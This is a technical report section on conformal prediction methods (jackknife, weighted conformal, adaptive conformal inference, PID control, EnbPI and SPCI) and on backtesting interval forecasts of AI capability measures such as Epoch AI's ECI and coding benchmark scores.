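### Middle points on a trend

Errors at middle points understate the error of a real forecast, but how much depends on why the records miss the line.

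If the records scatter independently around a straight trend with standard deviation σ, the jackknife errors from the twelve records have a typical size of 1.10σ, only slightly below the 1.15σ standard deviation of a forecast for the next release on 9 June 2026. The difference is small because the later records help estimate the slope but contain no information about the noise in the record left out. A year after GPT-5.5 Pro, the forecast's standard deviation is 1.45σ, so margins from middle points would be much too narrow.

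In a random walk, the values after a left-out point contain information about it. If the drift is known and the forecaster makes the best possible use of both neighbours, the error at a middle point has half the variance of one step, while the error of a real forecast from the latest value has the full variance. With normal steps and plenty of data, a nominal 90% jackknife interval therefore covers only 76% of outcomes.

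Leaving out a window moves the later neighbour further away. The variance at the left-out point becomes (τ + 1)/(τ + 2) of a full step, which gives the following coverage:

| Window length τ | Coverage of a nominal 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 (jackknife) | 76% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 10 | 88% |

The coverage approaches 90% only slowly, because a random walk never forgets a step.

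A long enough window removes everything after the left-out record, so each forecast uses only the past. This is the same as refitting after each release. It removes the advantage of hindsight, but leaves the earliest records with too few predecessors to fit a line. For GPT-5.3 Codex, hindsight made the error larger. The error was −0.96 with the later records included and −0.02 without them, because the strong results of GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro raised the line.

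The window also keeps the record just before the target, so it imitates a forecast of the next release. Imitating a year-ahead forecast would mean also leaving out about a year of earlier records, and there are only twelve records in total. For the ECI, leaving out a window is a reasonable check on the split interval for the next release, but it can't supply the missing year-ahead errors.

### Whole series as calibration data

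Pooling adds calibration errors from other series. *Conformal Time-Series Forecasting* (Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar, 2021) proposes a way to do this for multi-step neural-network forecasts. Each complete series counts as one observation. The analyst trains the network on some of the series, forecasts the others, and records one error per calibration series at each horizon. According to the survey *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data*, the method uses a Bonferroni correction to cover all the horizons together.

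If the series are exchangeable with one another, dependence within each series does not invalidate the conformal interval at any one horizon. With twenty calibration series, the new series' error at that horizon is equally likely to have any of the 21 possible ranks, even if each series is a random walk.

This assumption is natural for, say, the medical records of unrelated patients. Each patient's series starts on a different day, and one patient's bad week has little to do with another's. But AI benchmarks share a calendar, and the same models produce the scores on all of them.

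*Conformal Predictions for Longitudinal Data* (2023) distinguishes two easily confused kinds of coverage. Cross-sectional coverage is measured over the different series at a fixed time, and longitudinal coverage is measured over time for one series. If an analyst makes intervals for fifty benchmarks every year for ten years, and all fifty hold in the first nine years but fail in the tenth, each benchmark has 90% longitudinal coverage over the decade. But cross-sectional coverage is 100% in the first nine years and zero in the tenth, so using fifty benchmarks would not have protected someone who relied on the intervals that year.

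Cross-sectional calibration could prevent this only if the calibration errors came from the year being forecast. For a forecast of next year, those errors don't exist yet for any benchmark.

### Leaving out one benchmark

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, use other benchmarks to calibrate a different kind of prediction. They collected public scores for 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks as of May 2026 and found 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores (23.3%). Their predictor, BenchPress, estimates the missing scores, mostly on the logit scale, by adding an overall level, an adjustment for the AI model, an adjustment for the benchmark and a correction based on two factors shared by all the benchmarks.

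One experiment tested how intervals narrow as a benchmark gathers results. It used the 23 benchmarks with at least 30 scores and held out ten scores from each. For each benchmark in turn, it revealed between 5 and 20 of the remaining scores, hid the rest, and left all the other benchmarks visible. The margin for each benchmark came from the prediction errors on the other 22.

| Scores revealed | Coverage of 80% intervals | Median width (points) | Median absolute error (points) |
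|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79.9% | 32.3 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 79.8% | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 80.0% | 23.3 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 79.8% | 23.0 | 4.7 |

Coverage almost exactly matched the target. The intervals were wide compared with the median error, which suggests that most predictions were accurate and a minority were far off.

The design can also give a guarantee if the benchmarks are exchangeable. The ten errors from one benchmark may be closely related, so the analyst should count benchmarks, not scores. With 22 calibration benchmarks and an 80% target, the margin should be at the 84th percentile of the pooled errors (0.8 × 23/22 ≈ 0.84) instead of the 80th. A 90% interval needs at least nine benchmarks, the same minimum as for single errors.

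But this coverage applies to filling gaps in a table of scores. When BenchPress predicts an AI model's score on one benchmark, it usually has that model's scores on others, which indicate how capable the model is. Someone forecasting a future release doesn't have those scores.

In another experiment, which is closer to forecasting, Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress on 27 AI models. For each one, they trained it only on models released earlier, then revealed a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the revealed scores count as predictions with zero error. For example, Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores in the table, so with ten revealed, its median error of 0.5 points is roughly the smallest of the eleven real prediction errors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also don't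 report interval coverage for this experiment, and even the one-score case needs a score from an AI model that already exists.

### Why fifty benchmarks are not fifty tests

The same paper has direct evidence that benchmarks move together. Among groups of AI models with complete results on the same benchmarks, a single factor explained 78% to 90% of the variation in scores. The factor tracks general capability, and 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with it. A new generation of models with more general capability therefore tends to score higher on nearly all of them.

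*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) builds this into a statistical model. In it, each family of AI models has hidden abilities that reflect its architecture and training, and these abilities affect its scores on every benchmark that draws on them. The scores are independent only once the abilities are known. Nobody knows them before the family's release, so unexpectedly strong or weak abilities lead to unexpected scores on many benchmarks at once.

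A simple formula shows how little the extra benchmarks can add. If the forecast errors on m benchmarks at one date have equal variances and a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is only as precise as the average of

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With ρ = 0.8, fifty benchmarks are worth 1.2 independent errors, and no number of benchmarks is worth more than 1.25. The factor's share of the variation describes differences between AI models, not forecast errors, and a good trend forecast might remove some of the correlation. But even with ρ = 0.3, fifty benchmarks are worth only about three independent errors.

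The effect on coverage can be large. Suppose each benchmark's error is the sum of a shock common to all benchmarks and an independent part specific to that benchmark. Both are normal, and the common shock makes up 80% of the variance. An analyst sets a 90% margin using a very large number of benchmarks at one past date, then applies it at a later date with a new common shock. On average, the intervals cover about 76% of outcomes. If the common shock was zero at the calibration date, coverage drops to 54%, and the analyst could not detect the problem from the calibration errors, even with thousands of them.

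The 2024 speed-up in both the ECI and METR's time horizons looks like a common shock of this kind. Pooling the two series' errors from before the speed-up would have seemed to double the calibration data, but none of those errors would have reflected the change.

An analyst with many benchmarks can allow for their moving together by treating each date as one observation and using the largest error across all the benchmarks at that date as its conformity score. A finite 90% interval still needs at least nine dates, however many benchmarks there are, and preferably the forecast periods don't overlap.

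Pooling still helps estimate properties specific to each benchmark, such as how noisy its scores are or how progress slows near its ceiling. It can also make each record more precise, as the ECI already does.

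## Adjusting the interval when the trend changes

After a change like the 2024 speed-up, old forecast errors are a poor guide to new ones. An analyst can give the old errors less weight, or widen the interval after each miss and narrow it after each hit. Both methods work well with hundreds of observations, but with only a dozen frontier releases, reweighting hardly changes the interval and widening it after misses often makes it infinite.

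### Weighting recent errors more heavily

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let each past error count for a different amount. The analyst gives error i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the unknown new error a weight of 1. Dividing by the total turns the weights into shares:

w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

The margin q is the smallest past error for which the errors no larger than it have a combined share of at least 1 − α. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary split conformal rule. A common choice for a drifting series is a geometric discount, which gives the latest error a weight of ρ, the one before it ρ², and so on, for some ρ below 1.

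In the ECI example with ρ = 0.9, the weights of the six calibration errors run from 0.53 for GPT-5 Pro to 0.90 for GPT-5.5 Pro. They add up to 4.22, so the total weight including the new error is 5.22. The five smallest errors account for 71% of that total, too little for an 80% interval. Adding the largest error brings the share to 81%, so q is 2.33 and the interval does not change.

No other geometric discount would have narrowed the interval either. For ρ above about 0.885, q is still the largest error. Below that, the past weights add up to less than 4 and the interval is infinite.

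A finite interval requires past weights that sum to at least (1 − α)/α, which is 9 for 90% coverage. With twelve errors, this means

ρ + ρ² + … + ρ¹² ≥ 9,

so ρ can't be lower than about 0.955. At that value, the oldest of the twelve errors still has 60% of the weight of the newest. An error's weight takes 15 releases to halve, or more than two years at the ECI's average pace. Even with an endless supply of past errors, ρ would have to be at least 0.9.

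Within these limits, if there are fewer than 19 past errors, q is either the largest of them or infinite, so a geometric discount can't narrow a 90% interval.

Dropping old errors altogether works better in a short series. If the analyst had decided in advance to use only the latest four errors, q would have been 1.47 and the 80% interval for Claude Fable 5 would have run from 160.58 to 163.52. This interval is narrower than the original and contains the actual score of 162.48, but coverage under exchangeability falls from 86% to 80%. The analyst has to choose which errors to keep before seeing them, because the guarantee requires fixed weights. Dropping GPT-5 Pro's error because it is the largest would make the interval too narrow.

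### How much coverage a change can cost

Weighted conformal prediction has a coverage bound that holds for any series. Let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the distribution of the scores in their actual order and their distribution after the new score and score i trade places. Then coverage is at least

1 − α − (w̃₁d₁ + w̃₂d₂ + … + w̃ₙdₙ).

The proof has three steps:

1. In any list of scores, those above the weighted (1 − α) quantile have a combined share of at most α. If we draw a position at random, with probabilities equal to the shares, the chance of drawing one of those scores is therefore at most α.
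2. Draw a position K this way and swap the new score with the score there. If the original interval missed, the new score is also above the weighted quantile of the swapped list. This works because no past weight exceeds 1, so the swap can't raise the quantile above the original margin.
3. Swapping with position i changes the probability of any event by at most dᵢ. Averaging over the positions adds the weighted sum of the distances to α.

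Weighting does not weaken the guarantee if the data are exchangeable, because every distance is then zero. If old errors come from a different distribution, giving them smaller weights reduces their contribution to the bound. Setting all the weights to zero removes the loss but makes the interval infinite.

With twelve errors, weighting reduces the possible loss of coverage only slightly. Suppose the errors are independent and their distribution changed completely six releases ago. The bound on the loss is 6/13, or 46 percentage points, without weights and 39 points with ρ = 0.955. If the distribution instead drifts by at most 0.01 in total variation distance per release, weighting lowers the bound from 12 points to 11.

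Longer series allow stronger discounting. Barber and colleagues simulated 2,000 observations from a regression whose coefficients either changed suddenly two times or drifted throughout. They set ρ to 0.99 and aimed for 90% coverage. In one version they also gave recent observations more weight when fitting the forecaster.

| Method | Coverage, sudden changes | Width | Coverage, gradual drift | Width |
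|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 83.5% | 5.99 | 83.8% | 3.73 |
| Weighted errors | 88.4% | 6.83 | 88.8% | 4.29 |
| Weighted errors and weighted fit | 90.6% | 4.13 | 90.7% | 3.45 |

Weighting the errors alone restored most of the coverage by widening the intervals. Weighting the fit as well made the intervals narrower than the original ones, because the forecaster became more accurate. The results were similar on 3,444 half-hourly observations of electricity transfers between two Australian states, where coverage rose from 85.2% to 89.3% and the intervals became slightly narrower.

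### Why swapping is a harsh test for dependent errors

The bound is much less useful when neighbouring errors are strongly dependent. Barber and Pananjady point out that moving the newest observation to an earlier position can substantially change the joint distribution, even in a stationary series such as the coin series.

An AR(1) series shows how large the swap distance can be. If the values have a variance of 1, subtracting φ times the previous value leaves only noise with variance 1 − φ². If a distant value replaces the previous one, the same subtraction gives a variance of nearly 1 + φ². For normally distributed errors, these two distributions are 0.12 apart when φ = 0.5 and 0.49 apart when φ = 0.9. The swap distance is at least as large as these values, and it doesn't shrink as the series grows.

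The bound based on the switch coefficient does shrink for such a series, because it deletes the observations next to the join before comparing the two orders. Weights therefore help more against slow drift or an old break than against autocorrelation.

Here too, only dependence in the forecast errors matters. Barber and colleagues analyse a regression with a strongly autocorrelated explanatory variable but independent errors. The swap distance for the residuals shrinks towards zero as data accumulate.

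### Widening the interval after a miss

Weights have to be fixed in advance. Adaptive conformal inference, or ACI, instead responds to the interval's record so far. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate α with a working rate αₜ, which the analyst updates after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 if it contained the outcome, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers the working rate, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises the rate slightly.

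With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.045 and each hit raises it by 0.005. An invented sequence of seven releases shows what can happen:

| Release | Working rate | Past errors needed for a finite interval | Outcome | Next working rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 9 | hit | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 9 | hit | 0.110 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 9 | miss | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.065 | 15 | hit | 0.070 |
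| 5 | 0.070 | 14 | miss | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.025 | 39 | miss | −0.020 |
| 7 | −0.020 | infinite however many there are | hit | −0.015 |

With 1,000 past errors, the first six intervals would be finite, and the misses would widen them smoothly. But if an analyst starts with only nine errors and the first interval misses, the next four intervals are infinite, even if the analyst adds each new outcome to the calibration set. On the ECI, that would leave the analyst without a usable forecast for about seven months.

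The method would have made no difference to the ECI example at 80% coverage. The fixed line's intervals, starting with four calibration errors, would have contained the next three records, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, which would have raised the working rate from 0.20 to 0.23. The margin would have stayed at the largest error, 2.33, for all three records and for the next release.

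ACI's margin is based on past errors, so its finite intervals can't be wider than the largest of those errors allows. If every error after a break in the trend is larger than any before it, ACI's intervals will be either too narrow or infinite until some of the new errors enter the calibration set.

### The long-run guarantee

ACI is appealing because its guarantee requires no assumptions about the data. The working rate can never fall below −γ, because once it is negative the interval is infinite and must contain the next outcome, which raises the rate. It can never exceed 1 + γ, because above 1 the interval is empty and must miss, which lowers the rate.

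After T forecasts, the working rate has moved from its starting value α₁ by γ times (Tα − the number of misses). Since the rate is confined to a limited range, so is the difference between the number of misses and the target number. Dividing by T gives

|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

With a step of 0.05 and a starting rate of 0.1, the right-hand side is 19/T. After 13 releases it is 1.46, which rules nothing out because two rates can't differ by more than 1. It falls to 5 percentage points only after 380 releases, which would take 55 years at one ECI record every 53 days.

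The published bound is the same for too many misses as for too few, but the same argument gives a much tighter limit on too many. The working rate starts only 0.15 above its minimum, so the number of misses can exceed a tenth of the forecasts by at most 0.15/0.05 = 3. After 13 releases, there can be at most four misses. This limit holds because the intervals can become infinite, which happens after three misses in a row, if not sooner.

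A larger step makes the guarantee take effect sooner but makes the intervals less steady. With γ = 1, the bound is 1.9/T and reaches 5 points after 38 releases. But one miss then lowers the working rate from 0.1 to −0.8, and at least eight infinite intervals follow. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 in their experiments to keep the intervals steady. Their theory suggests a larger step when the distribution changes faster, but it gives no practical way to calculate the best one.

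"Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift" tests ACI on far more data than any AI forecaster has. One experiment predicted the daily volatility of stock prices, calibrating on the previous 1,250 trading days. With a fixed error rate, coverage of Fannie Mae's volatility fell well below 90% during the 2008 financial crisis. With ACI, it stayed about as close to 90% as chance would allow. ACI also kept coverage near its target in a replay of the 2020 US election night, in which results from about 3,000 counties arrived in order of time zone.

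### What it leaves open about the next release

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes long-run coverage as a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. A forecaster who reports an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time has exactly 90% long-run coverage, but none of those intervals is informative. Misses can also cluster after a change in trend, as with the fifty benchmarks whose intervals held for nine years and all failed in the tenth.

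Gibbs and Candès also give a result for individual forecasts when the data change slowly. They model the environment as moving between hidden states, each with its own error distribution. They show that the coverage of individual forecasts is typically close to the target if the best working rate changes little from one step to the next. This result does not cover a jump as large as the arrival of reasoning models.

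The method also assumes that the analyst learns each outcome before making the next forecast. With year-ahead forecasts, the analyst waits a year to learn whether the first interval contained the outcome, and may have issued six more forecasts by then. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed outcomes as an open problem.

### Controlling the margin directly

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, borrow a method that engineers use in devices such as thermostats. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three corrections that such a controller combines:

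- The proportional part raises the margin q by η(1 − α) after a miss and lowers it by ηα after a hit, where η is a step size in the units of the forecast. This part is called quantile tracking.
- The integral part adds a correction based on the running total of misses above or below the target, and grows stronger as that total grows.
- The derivative part is a second forecasting model, the scorecaster, which predicts the size of the next error.

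Quantile tracking relies on feedback instead of exchangeability. Its long-run guarantee needs no probability model for the data but, like ACI's, applies only to average coverage over many forecasts. ACI is a special case that adjusts a probability rather than the margin. Adjusting the margin directly keeps the interval from suddenly becoming infinitely wide.

But the adjustment can be slow. The usual choice of η is a tenth of the largest recent error. Suppose the margin is 2.33 points when the trend breaks, and every later record is 7.4 points above the old line, the same distance o1-mini was above the pre-reasoning trend. Each miss raises the margin by 0.67 points, so quantile tracking alone needs eight misses in a row to catch up, which takes more than a year at the ECI's pace. Refitting the line would help much sooner.

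A good scorecaster can predict errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested PID control on four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California. Over ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–2021, the official ensemble's 80% intervals missed eight times. The PID intervals missed three times, because the scorecaster had learned from the ensemble's errors in the other states. Someone forecasting AI progress could try the same with errors on other benchmarks, but would have only a few past errors to learn how they are related.

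The user must also choose the controller's settings. In *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran 343 versions of the controller on the same simulated forecasts. Coverage was between 90.1% and 90.9% for all of them, against a target of 90%, so the settings barely affected the long-run average. They matter more after a break. Liu and colleagues explain that an aggressive controller may restore coverage quickly but then swing between wide and narrow intervals, while a slow one may miss too often for a long time. They therefore average the margins of many controllers, giving more weight to those with narrow intervals and few misses. In the simulation, this narrowed the intervals by about 2% compared with a single standard controller.

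### Learning from the pattern of errors

Two methods by Chen Xu and Yao Xie again rely on assumptions about the errors. *Conformal prediction for time series* (Xu and Xie, 2020) introduces EnbPI, short for ensemble batch prediction intervals. EnbPI fits 20 to 50 copies of a forecaster to random resamples of the data. For each past observation, it averages the forecasts of the copies that were not fitted to it and records the error. The interval uses quantiles of the most recent errors, and new errors replace the oldest ones without refitting.

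In place of exchangeability, EnbPI needs much the same conditions as the block permutations: stationary errors with fading dependence, and a forecaster that approaches the true relationship. Even with independent errors and a perfect forecaster, the bound on the coverage error is

12√(ln(16T)/T),

where T is the number of past errors. Bringing it below 10 percentage points takes more than 200,000 errors. Xu and Xie call this a worst-case analysis, and coverage in their simulations was close to the target even with small samples. On a trending series, EnbPI shares the jackknife's problem that the forecaster can use later observations to predict earlier ones.

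EnbPI also gives every interval in a batch the same width. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) calls this a major limitation, because some periods are more volatile than others. *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series* (Xu and Xie, 2022) addresses it with SPCI, which predicts the quantiles of the next error from the last few errors. If large errors tend to follow large errors, the interval widens after a large error and narrows again when errors are small.

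SPCI thus uses the dependence between errors instead of assuming exchangeability. It assumes that the relationship between past and future errors is stable, that dependence fades as errors get further apart in time, and that there is enough data to learn the relationship. Its guarantee for dependent data holds only as the sample grows without limit. If the model predicted each error from the previous three, twelve errors would give it nine examples to learn from.

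With plenty of data, SPCI produced much narrower intervals than EnbPI or ACI. On wind-speed data with a 90% target, its average width was 2.65, compared with 6.38 for EnbPI and 9.34 for ACI, and all three covered at least 93% of outcomes. SPCI did less well in a simulation where the relationship itself changed suddenly. It covered 87% of outcomes, while weighted conformal prediction covered 91% with slightly wider intervals.

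### A benchmark on monthly sales

Independent tests can give a different ranking. In Sabashvili's January 2026 benchmark, separate calibration at each horizon did best among methods that included ACI, EnbPI and SPCI. The benchmark used monthly sales series from several countries, covering entertainment, fashion, restaurants and electronics. Sabashvili ran every method with its default settings on 12-month forecasts from ARIMA, a standard family of time-series models.

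| Method | Met the 90% target? |
|---|---|
| Separate calibration at each horizon | Yes |
| ACI | Yes |
| AcMCP, a PID-style method for several horizons | Yes |
| Calibration across whole series | Yes, for the whole 12-month path |
| ARIMA's own intervals, assuming normal errors | Yes |
| Cross-validated intervals from the Nixtla software library | No |
| EnbPI | No |
| SPCI | No, with the lowest coverage of all |

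Separate calibration had the best combined score for width and misses, followed by ARIMA's own intervals, which assume normal errors, and then ACI. The differences between the three were too small to detect until Sabashvili added more series. ACI's adaptation to change therefore brought no advantage on these data.

SPCI's poor result may partly reflect the default settings and the long horizon. Its developers had mostly tested it on one-step-ahead forecasts of longer series, such as hourly solar power. Sabashvili suggests that methods relying on a particular pattern in the errors can become overconfident when that pattern is absent. AI capability data resemble short monthly sales series more than hourly power data, so the poor result is a reason to be wary of SPCI for the ECI. But the benchmark reports averages over thousands of series, which don't show how each method performed just after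 a break.

### Hourly scores for AI agents

*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, applies these methods to far more frequent data, hourly scores for 50 AI agents. The score combines benchmark results (35%), adoption (25%), public sentiment (20%) and the health of the surrounding software project (20%). The forecaster predicts that each agent's score will move slightly towards the average.

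For forecasts 24 hours ahead, split conformal intervals came within 2 percentage points of the target coverage at every level tested. At an 80% target, they covered 81%. Intervals that assumed normal errors covered 83% and were about 5% wider, so the conformal intervals had only a small advantage at this horizon. Their advantage was larger one hour ahead, where the normal-error intervals covered 94% and were about 30% wider.

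The study also tracked the intervals around a new release of Windsurf, a coding agent. ACI's intervals widened by 35% within six hours and returned to their normal width over the next 48 hours. Split conformal's intervals stayed the same width, and their coverage fell. In quiet periods, ACI's intervals were 8% wider than split conformal's, a modest loss of precision in return for protection when the trend changes.

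Average coverage hid large differences between agents. Among the 15 agents on which public sentiment differed most from one platform to another, coverage averaged only 64.6%. Calibrating these agents separately raised it to 80.4% and widened their intervals by 22%. The paper gives inconsistent counts of volatile agents with coverage below 75%, reporting five in one place and eleven in another.

This is limited evidence about forecasting AI capability, because benchmark results make up only about a third of the score and the hourly movement probably comes mostly from the other parts, such as sentiment. In an exploratory comparison of 11 agents, the full score had almost no correlation (0.03) with results on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. Gao and colleagues attribute the low correlation to closed-source agents, which get no credit for adoption.

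How often new data arrives matters even more. With hourly scores, ACI's 380 outcomes arrive in 16 days, though neighbouring 24-hour forecasts overlap almost entirely, so they contain much less independent information. After the Windsurf release, the intervals widened within six outcomes and settled within 48. On the ECI frontier, six new records take about ten months and 48 take about seven years, by which time the trend may well have changed again.

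## Judging an interval by its record

With a dozen records, an analyst can't confirm in advance that forecast errors will behave as the coverage proofs require. The analyst can also judge a method by counting how often its past intervals contained the outcome. The count has to be set up carefully, and for AI capability the track record is still so short that even a good one is weak evidence that the method works.

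### Running a rolling-origin backtest

A rolling-origin backtest makes the same kind of forecast from a series of past dates, each time using only what was known by then:

1. Before looking at any outcomes, write down the series, target, forecaster, scale, nominal coverage, first forecast date and rule for choosing calibration errors.
2. Go back to the first date and load the data as published at that time. This takes an archived copy, because Epoch AI and METR revise old values.
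3. Fit the forecaster, build the interval from errors whose outcomes were already known, and save both ends.
4. Move to the next date and repeat.
5. Compare each interval with its outcome and record a hit, a miss below or a miss above.
6. Report the number of forecasts, the misses on each side, the widths and the average interval score.

Counting misses above and below the interval separately can reveal a problem that isn't visible in the total. Suppose a 90% interval misses four times in 40 forecasts, and all four outcomes are above it. The total matches the expected 10%, but the forecaster may be underestimating progress. A planner who expected outcomes to exceed the upper limit 5% of the time would have seen it happen 10% of the time.

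Infinite intervals always count as hits, so the analyst should list them separately. Otherwise a method could get a perfect record by giving only infinite intervals, which are useless as forecasts.

### The interval score

Coverage alone rewards wide intervals, and width alone rewards narrow ones. The interval score combines the two. For an interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α and an outcome y, it is

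(u − l) + (2/α) × max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) × max(y − u, 0).

A lower interval score is better. The score equals the interval's width when the outcome falls inside the interval. When the outcome falls outside, the score adds a penalty of 2/α for every unit between the outcome and the interval, which is 20 per unit at 90% coverage.

Suppose one method gives 160 to 164 and another gives 158 to 168. If the outcome is 162, they score 4 and 10. If it is 164.5, the narrow interval misses by half a point and scores 4 + 20 × 0.5 = 14, while the wide one still scores 10.

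Because of the factor 2/α, forecasters get the lowest average score by reporting the interval they believe. Raising the upper end by a small amount d always adds d to the score, but subtracts (2/α) × d whenever the outcome is above the interval. These changes balance on average when the outcome is above the interval with probability α/2, or 5% for a 90% interval. The same holds at the lower end. With normal errors and a standard deviation of 1, the correct 90% interval has an average score of 4.1. Halving its width raises the average score to 6.3, and doubling it raises the average score to 6.6.

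Scores are comparable only between intervals for the same outcomes with the same nominal coverage.

### Three forecasts on the ECI

The September 2026 table allows a very small backtest. Starting with four calibration errors, an analyst can make 80% intervals for GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5. The table compares three of the forecasters used earlier.

| Forecaster | Errors on the three outcomes | Margin | Hits | Average interval score |
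|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line fixed after six records | +0.20, +1.47, +0.43 | 2.33 | 3 of 3 | 4.67 |
| Line refitted after each release | +1.32, +2.33, +0.70 | 2.33 | 3 of 3 | 4.67 |
| Fixed slope, starting from the latest record | +1.25, +1.28, −1.04 | 2.06 | 3 of 3 | 4.11 |

The third forecaster has the best score only because its error on GPT-5 Pro was smaller, and that error sets the margin in all nine intervals.

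GPT-5.5 Pro fell inside the refitted line's interval by less than 0.01 points, so a tiny revision could reduce the line's record from three hits out of three to two. Its average interval score would hardly change, because a miss of 0.01 points adds only 0.1 to one forecast's score. The interval score is therefore less sensitive than the hit count to outcomes near the edge.

This backtest also breaks the first two rules, because it uses revised scores from one snapshot and tests three forecasters that were already known to do reasonably well on these records.

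### What thirteen forecasts can prove

Even thirteen independent forecasts, as many as the ECI has reasoning records, would say little about coverage. The binomial distribution gives the chance of each number of misses:

| Misses in 13 forecasts | True coverage 90% | True coverage 80% | True coverage 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 37% | 18% | 5% |
| 2 | 24% | 27% | 14% |
| 3 or more | 13% | 50% | 80% |

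Three or more misses would not be surprising for an interval with true 90% coverage. An interval with only 80% coverage would have two or fewer misses half the time.

A test must require four misses to keep its false-alarm rate below 5%. With that threshold, it would detect 80% coverage only a quarter of the time and 70% coverage 58% of the time. Detecting 80% coverage four times out of five takes nearly 80 independent forecasts, or more than eleven years of ECI records at one every 53 days.

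A good record is just as hard to interpret. With one miss in thirteen, the 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from 64% to 99.8%.

Choosing among methods after seeing their records makes a good record even less informative. If ten methods each have 80% coverage and miss independently, the chance that at least one has no misses in thirteen forecasts is 43%. Variants of one method tend to miss together, which lowers that chance, but the best record still tends to overstate its method's coverage.

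Dependence usually weakens the evidence further. Suppose an analyst uses the same nine calibration errors for all thirteen forecasts, so that the margin is always the largest of the nine. Even if all 22 errors are exchangeable, the misses are dependent because they share a margin. Three or more misses occur exactly when the three largest of the 22 errors all belong to the new forecasts. The probability is

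13/22 × 12/21 × 11/20 = 18.6%,

compared with 13% for independent forecasts. The chance of no misses also rises, from 25% to 9/22, or 41%.

Misses can also cluster because the trend has changed. If an interval misses 10% of the time overall but 50% of the time right after a miss, thirteen forecasts have a 20% chance of including three or more misses and a 45% chance of including none. Thirteen such forecasts estimate coverage about as precisely as five or six independent ones.

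### A forecast of coding scores

Published forecasts of AI progress rarely come with even a short record. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list a lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's weaknesses. They recommend that independent institutions systematically compare the predictions of influential models with outcomes.

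*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) carefully backtests six ways to predict benchmark scores. Two methods use an S-curve to predict the score directly from release date or training compute. The other four first predict a general measure of capability with a straight line, then convert it to a benchmark score with an S-curve. The general measure is either the main factor behind a model's scores on several benchmarks or its Elo rating, which is based on users' choices between pairs of answers.

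Pimpale and colleagues ran the backtest on 38 AI models and six benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date and used each method to predict every group after the first, fitting it to all earlier groups. For the full methods, they scored only predictions for frontier models. The typical error (root mean square) ranged from 8.2 to 19.7 percentage points. The best method used release date to predict the main factor, and the second best, with an error of 9.5 points, used release date to predict Elo.

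They used the second for their forecasts because Elo ratings were available for nearly all frontier models. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, they forecast about 55% by early 2026 for AI models in a simple setup and about 85% for the best publicly known setups. Elsewhere the paper gives 54% and 87%. The higher forecast was a few points too high. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 at its release in November 2025. Checking the lower forecast would require running newer models in the same simple setup.

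This was a good point forecast, but the backtest measured typical error, not interval coverage. If we treat the 9.5 points as a standard deviation and assume normal errors, a 90% interval around 85% would run from 69% to 101%. It would contain the outcome but extend past the maximum score. The 9.5 points also come from other benchmarks and much shorter forecasts. Some test windows lasted only two months, while this forecast was made almost a year ahead, and Pimpale and colleagues warn that they have little evidence about longer periods.

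The paper forecasts that models with the best setups will reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the 95% interval for matching the expert baseline runs from August 2025 to May 2033. Both intervals come from resampling the data 10,000 times. Each benchmark will eventually supply one outcome, but these outcomes won't be independent tests of the intervals because all the forecasts share the same Elo trend.

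### The Rosetta Stone forecast

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* forecast a capability of about 4.4 for October 2028, so its forecast can't be checked for almost two years. One unit on its scale is about 24 ECI points, so 4.4 corresponds to an ECI of about 192.

So far the forecast is roughly on course. Working back from 4.4 at 0.55 units a year gives about 161 ECI points for June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.48. Between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, the frontier rose by the equivalent of 0.63 units a year. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI has since added benchmarks and refitted the scores.

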